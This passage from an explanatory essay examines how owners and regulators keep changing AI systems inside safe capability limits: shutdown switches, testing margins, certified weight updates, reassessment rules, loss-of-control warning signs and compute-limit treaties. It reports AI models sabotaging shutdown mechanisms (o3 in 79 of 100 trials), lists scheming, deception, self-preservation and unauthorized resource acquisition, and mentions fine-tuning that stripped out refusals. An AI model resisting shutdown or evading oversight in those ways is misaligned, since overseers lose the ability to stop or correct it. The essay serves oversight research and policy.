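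Nayebi also models the gradual loss of oversight with a control meter, *L*, which runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Risky actions raise it. As long as the agent commits none of the violations above, the chance that the meter ever exceeds a level λ within *T* rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2*T*)). For a level of 0.9 and 100 rounds, this upper bound is 99.6 percent, which offers little reassurance. The meter is still useful because it treats loss of control as something that can build up over many small steps.

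A reader of Nayebi's summary objected that an agent with ranked goals may never move on to the second, because it can always make achieving the first slightly more certain. Nayebi replied that the safety goals are tests that apply only to the current step, and that the agent passes the first test by waiting. The reader accepted that this works in the mathematics but doubted that developers could train a real AI to consider only the current step when pursuing its safety goals.

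Two further limits matter for systems that change. If someone alters the agent, no general method can determine in every case whether it will ever misbehave. Nayebi shows that checking a fixed number of steps is feasible and recommends repeating such checks. The proof that people benefit from the agent also assumes that an overseer stops it whenever its proposal looks harmful on the available evidence.

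### A switch that works by itself

Conitzer proposes a safeguard that relies less on vigilance. Designers would give the system the main goal of shutting itself down and make its useful task a secondary goal. They would arrange its surroundings so that any dangerous ability would also make it easy for the system to shut itself down. The system would work on its task while it was too weak to shut itself down, and would do so if it became too strong.

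This suits the idea of a safe band, because the system's capability triggers the shutdown. Conitzer gives an informal proof that no dangerous system would be built under this scheme, but the proof rests on strong assumptions. Designers must foresee every dangerous combination of abilities, capability must not jump past the trigger, and the system must pursue its goals as written. People must also treat a shutdown as a warning, though they might prefer to make the switch harder to reach and carry on. The safeguard can also become a hazard, since a system that people have relied on for years might reach the switch and shut down. Nor does it protect against slower reviewers or faster equipment, because these don't change the system's abilities.

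### Stopping systems in practice

Companies and governments have begun to write the power to stop AI into their rules. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models, published in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, much as Nayebi's ranking does. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so for now it is evidence only of what the company wants its models to do. The company plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

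Interruptibility is also one of ten principles for managing AI agents in the scientific consensus that Singapore convened in 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The contributors say that some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others, and that no single company or institution can make agents reliable and secure. An agent may run on one company's model, another's software and a third's computers, so its owner should know in advance which of them can stop it. The contributors also warn that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, which can make the oversight itself hard for human operators to understand. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), AISI reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, so people could take longer to notice a problem.

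The best evidence that people can still recall a leading model comes from June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the episode. The recall was possible because customers used the models through a service and had no copies of the weights.

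The withdrawal did not test whether anyone could have stopped the models quickly enough to halt harm already under way. It also could not undo what customers had done with them before June 12. Businesses could manage without those two models for almost three weeks. The same order would be harder to give and to obey if hospitals or power grids could not run without them.

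## How can a changing system be kept within its limits?

An owner may be able to act while a system is still drifting toward its limits, before an emergency stop is needed. To do this, the owner must know how far the system could drift before its next test.

### How often does a system need testing?

Let *M* be the margin, in points on some test of dangerous capability. Let *d* be the most that one update can add, *n* the number of updates between tests, and *e* the most by which the test can understate what the system can do. The system is sure to stay inside the safe band until the next test if

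*nd* + *e* < *M*.

Suppose the margin is 20, each update adds at most 8, and the error is at most 3. The owner can then allow two updates between tests, because 2 × 8 + 3 = 19. Three updates could bring the total to 27, which exceeds the margin.

Fewer updates are permitted as the system nears its limit. Suppose the next test shows that the two updates added 10 points. The margin is now 10, and a single further update could use up 11, made up of 8 for the update itself and 3 for the test's error. The owner would have to refuse the update, choose a smaller one or find a better test. A test that cut the error from 3 to 1 would be enough, because the total would then be 9.

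An owner can test a planned upgrade before installing it. A safety margin is needed mostly for drift caused by unplanned changes, such as notes an agent saves or a model update a supplier installs without asking the owner.

The number *d* is the hardest of these to know. Researchers can estimate a test's error by trying harder to draw out the system's abilities, and experts can at least argue about where the upper edge lies. But *d* is the maximum over every update that might happen, and past updates are only a sample. Suppose the largest of the last 20 updates added 8 points. If the next 20 are of the same kind, there is a 50 percent chance that at least one adds more than 8, because the largest of all 40 is equally likely to be in either set of 20. A new kind of update may add even more. When Anthropic tried an experimental scaffold on Claude Opus 4.6, the model's best result on one task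 more than doubled.

Anthropic has tried to use such a margin. The first version of its safety policy, from 2023, called for tests every three months and a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024 the company reported that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one field to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence. It had relied on rough predictions, which it thought posed little risk while capabilities rose smoothly with scale. It had also finished its latest tests three days late, and some of those tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed testing.

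Assessing a system less often but more carefully can be sensible. If capability rises by *r* points a month, lengthening the interval from three months to six adds 3*r* to the possible drift. The longer interval is safer only if the extra care reduces the assessment error by more than 3*r*, and judging that requires an estimate of *r*.

### Updates that cannot leave a region

Developers could know the most a model could drift if they built a limit into the update itself. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) compute a region around a model's current weights where a stated property always holds, such as getting at least 90 percent of a certain kind of question right. Developers can then train the model on any data by any method. If the new weights fall outside the region, a final step moves them to the nearest point inside it, so the guarantee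 holds even if an attacker chose the data.

In the simplest version, the region is a box, which sets a lowest and a highest permitted value for each weight. To check a box, the method calculates the range of outputs that the permitted weights could produce. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by one weight and answer yes if the result is above 4. With a weight of 2 and an input of 3, the result is 6. If the box allows weights from 1.5 to 2.5, the result for that input lies between 4.5 and 7.5, so the answer is yes for every weight in the box. For a real network, the method repeats this calculation layer by layer for many test examples, and counts an example as correct only if it stays correct in the worst case. It alternates between widening the box and narrowing it when too few examples pass.

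Checking a box takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally. On two small digit-recognition tasks, training with the guarantee took 43 seconds, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training.

The loss of flexibility can be more serious. In one experiment, a network learned to recognize two digits and then two more, and had to tell all four apart. When it trained inside a plain box, it got 20 percent right on the second pair. Results improved when the researchers froze some weights and computed the box for the rest. When they used a sample of the second task to choose which weights to freeze, accuracy on that task averaged 73 percent at the best setting. Without such a sample, no setting averaged more than 39 percent. The method therefore works best when the owner knows roughly what the system will have to learn next.

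Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues also applied the method to programs that detect hateful comments. They left the language models frozen and trained only a final layer that sorts the models' numerical summaries of each comment. After they retrained the programs on other collections of comments, the method could often guarantee that the programs had kept a substantial part of their original accuracy, sometimes with a slight loss on the new data.

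They did not certify updates to a whole language model, which would be difficult with the method as it stands. The calculated ranges become too wide in deep networks because the calculation treats numbers that depend on one another as if they were independent. If a weight lies between 1 and 2, subtracting it from itself gives 0, but subtracting the range from itself gives anything from −1 to 1. These errors accumulate from layer to layer until the method can permit almost no change to the early layers.

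The guarantee also covers only the property someone specified. These experiments protected accuracy on an earlier task, which does not stop a model from gaining a dangerous skill. In principle the property could be a ceiling, such as a maximum score on questions about toxic chemistry, but the guarantee would cover only those questions, and a user might still draw out the same knowledge in another way. The property is an average, so rare disastrous answers can still occur, and the guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the test questions. Even if they do, an owner who measures 90 percent accuracy on 1,000 test questions can claim only about 86 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the formula Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use.

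This method has the advantage of determining which weights are allowed before training starts, whereas SafeAnchor restricts changes to the weights without a proof and the Two-Gate rule tests each edit after someone has proposed it. But limiting the weights does not limit what the system gains from new tools, notes or computing power, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave out the step that moves them back within the limits.

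### When does a changed system need a new assessment?

Where nobody can prove a limit on drift, a rule can require a new assessment after certain changes, as rules for medical devices do. A program that finds tumours in scans can improve as its maker collects more scans, but seeking a new approval for every improvement would take too long. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes which changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The regulator approves the plan together with the device, and changes that follow the plan need no new application. The US Food and Drug Administration and its counterparts in Canada and Britain published principles for these plans in 2023. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that the American guidelines allow planned updates only if the maker can show beforehand that the updates are safe.

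Such a plan suits a bounded system because it lists the permitted changes. A change that nobody anticipated falls outside the plan and needs a new decision, whereas a list of forbidden changes would allow it. The plan works less well for an agent that writes its own tools, since its maker cannot describe those tools a year ahead. The maker could still commit to limits on them, for example that no tool will send data outside the laboratory.

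The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, draws a similar line for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider set out in advance do not count. Anyone else who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and so does anyone who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk. A hospital that turned the laboratory assistant into an adviser on treatments would probably take on those duties.

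Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Computing power is easy to measure but a poor sign of danger. Qi and colleagues undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals with ten examples, which took far less computing power than that limit.

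AI companies set their own triggers for reassessing risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, commits the company to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic will publish an analysis whenever it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. If it concludes that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or of automated research, it will publish an analysis within 30 days.

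These triggers depend on the company's own judgment that something important has changed. Because they refer to models, a new scaffold for an old model could wait for the next regular report, even if it added more capability than a new model would. The company must bring in an outside reviewer only if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review, or if a model crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public report leaves out important information.

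The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it or releasing its weights. This comes closer to what a bounded system needs, since changing how a model is deployed can matter as much as changing the model itself. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, set a goal of testing models for every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Such a rule leaves less to judgment, but it would miss a large jump in capability that came from a small change.

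A new assessment must also lead to action. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reduce the risks of its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The current policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the recommendations alone. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would determine the pace of development. It does promise to delay development where necessary if it has a clear lead in highly capable models. An owner who relies on Anthropic's models can therefore expect to learn about a rise in risk, but cannot count on the company to withhold the model that caused it.

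### Who adds up the changes?

Most of these rules apply to one party at a time, but a system's drift adds up across several. Suppose the laboratory assistant's margin is again 20 points. The developer updates the model, a software firm improves the scaffold, and the laboratory pays for more computing. Each change adds 7 points, so each party can truthfully say that its own change is well within the margin, but together the changes add 21 points and exceed it.

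Goemans and colleagues want to keep the rules for models and add rules at four other levels, each of which could catch changes that a model's developer cannot see:

| What to govern | Example of a measure | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The maker of an unusually strong coding agent tests it as a model developer would | Finding the few makers that matter among a great many |
| Firms | A company reviews a model again before giving it longer to reason | Reviews can turn into paperwork, and they do not reach people using open weights |
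| Agents | Every agent has an identity and limits on what it can access | Tests of one agent do not show how several will interact |
| Cloud services | Providers check who their customers are and watch for unusual computing use | Privacy rules, and dangerous use may look ordinary |

The cloud measures matter most for capability that comes from extra computing at run time. Goemans and colleagues think the measures would work best together. If an automated filter flagged possible work on a pathogen and the same customer's computing use jumped, the provider might have grounds to inspect specific records. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether this would be lawful, affordable and technically possible.

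They also suggest that developers test what a particular kind of user could get out of a model with a given amount of money and time, which is more realistic than trying to find the most the model could ever do. Developers could then watch public leaderboards and software sites for new techniques and retest old models when one appears. This would make the owner of a bounded system less likely to lose its margin because of a scaffold that someone else invented.

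None of the four levels makes anyone responsible for the total change. The owner is the natural choice because only the owner has a reason to care about all of the changes, but the owner can add them up only if suppliers announce theirs. A contract could require suppliers to give notice of every change to the model or the scaffold, and give the owner the right to keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

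Some harm will get past all of these controls, so Goemans and colleagues would also make society harder to damage. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen what customers ask for, which makes it harder to turn a dangerous design into a dangerous organism. Measures like this raise the upper edge of the safe band, so the same system has a wider margin.

### Warning signs

Between tests, an owner can watch for signs that control is weakening. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology adapt a method that American intelligence analysts developed during the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts decide in advance which events would signal trouble, then look for evidence of them. The paper lists seven signs for AI: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources,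 goal misgeneralization, and drift in a model's behaviour.

One proposed scale of warning levels runs from 0 to 5. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same sign. Level 3 means consistent patterns across different products, and level 4 means widespread incidents with measurable harm. At level 5, control has failed and corrective measures can no longer repair it.

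Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite, among other evidence, an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down in 79 of 100 initial trials. Clearer instructions reduced such sabotage but did not eliminate it in every model tested. They say that all seven signs have appeared both in experiments and in real use. By their definitions that means at least level 2, although they decline to name a current level.

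A scale that counts incidents can mislead. If people use AI ten times as much and the rate of incidents per use stays the same, there will be ten times as many incidents, and the level may rise even though no system has become less safe. Warnings may also come late. The paper concedes that by level 4 the systems may already be widely used, and that there may be too little time to contain a failure after detecting it.

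The larger gap for a bounded system is that most of the seven signs concern its tendencies rather than its capabilities. A drug-discovery system could become able to design a nerve agent without deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. Its owner also needs to track its capabilities and the condition of the people and equipment around it.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to examine those surroundings. STAMP is a safety engineering method that treats an organization and its machines as a loop in which people give commands, the system acts, and instruments report back to the people. The designers set constraints, such as requiring approval for every experiment, and they have lost control whenever the system operates outside them, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

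An analyst using the method looks for four faults in the commands: someone fails to give a necessary command, gives an unnecessary one, gives one at the wrong time, or keeps one in force for too long or too short a time. The analyst then asks how each fault could happen. A common cause is that the people in charge have an outdated understanding of the system. For example, the laboratory's reviewers might have learned their job on last year's assistant and still be checking for mistakes the new one no longer makes.

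Controls often decay because nothing goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues describe organizations that take a run of safe years as proof that their precautions were unnecessary, and then relax them. But a safe record is weaker evidence than it seems. If a system had an 8 percent chance of an accident each month, it would still have about a 5 percent chance of going three years without one (0.92^36). By then several precautions may have lapsed, and a single event can expose all the lapses at once.

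Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits of the controls themselves, and a procedure for checking every proposed change for new weaknesses before making it. An audit of the laboratory could find, for example, that reviewers now approve proposals without reading them. So far the analysis covers one simple loop in which people supervise an AI system in operation. It leaves self-improving systems and groups of agents for later work. People's understanding of the system would go out of date fastest in those cases.

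### Forbidding some changes

If nobody can say how much a kind of change might add to drift, no finite margin is sure to cover it. The safe course is to forbid that kind of change, so that it adds nothing while the ban holds. An owner can do this without a new law. The laboratory could keep the assistant's weights fixed, block it from installing software and store its permissions where it cannot edit them.

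Such bans reduce performance. In SEABench, agents that could not update themselves completed about a quarter fewer of the later tasks than agents that could. An owner might accept that loss for a system near the edge of the band but not for one far below it.

A ban by one owner does not bind anyone else, and the case for a public ban is strongest for changes that could spread far beyond the owner who makes them. If AI systems took over AI research, each generation could build a stronger one within months, and the next might arrive before safety tests on the current one were finished. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, but it has not become law. In November, the magazine Reason reported that Casar had called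 a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Its article argued that the wider act would criminalize today's AI.

The narrower ban also needs a definition of what it covers. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. A law against any use of AI in building AI would forbid that work, along with the use of ordinary programming assistants. Banning only fully autonomous development would allow both, but the ban might then take effect only when the process was already hard to stop.

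Anthropic has had to define a similar threshold for its own policy. The company will consider research automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier rate and automation is a plausible cause. If a normal year brings as much progress as a ninefold increase in the scale of training, doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase. A law could borrow either test, but a regulator would find both hard to apply. Even METR could not settle how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

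Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) avoid part of this problem by limiting computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need the coalition's approval and monitoring. Existing AI systems could stay in use. The halt would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

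Many experts put the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent. Scher and colleagues point out that governments strictly control industries such as nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. They also argue that a country cannot solve the problem by stopping alone. They estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

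Enforcement would rely on hardware. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could locate the chips and check how they are being used. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. A hidden project of that size could evade monitoring but not quickly train a model at the prohibited scale.

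The agreement would also prohibit some research, because better algorithms let developers train stronger models with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues compare this ban to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research, and say they want to keep it as narrow as possible. But ideas are harder to inspect than chips, and an official would still have to decide whether a paper on more efficient medical software was also a step toward superintelligence.

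They acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. The agreement could create some openings for authoritarian rule, although they think the present course creates more. They also say the political will for it does not exist.

Much of the drift in existing systems would continue even under a perfectly enforced limit on training, because new scaffolds and more run-time computing could still extend what a finished model can do. An owner would still need margins, tests and controls, but would no longer face the large jump in capability that comes with each new generation of models.

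A fixed limit on training compute would allow more capable systems as algorithms improved. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would after four years produce a system that takes about 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train today. The research ban is meant to slow this progress, but to the extent that it failed, the coalition would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would outlaw training that had been legal the year before.
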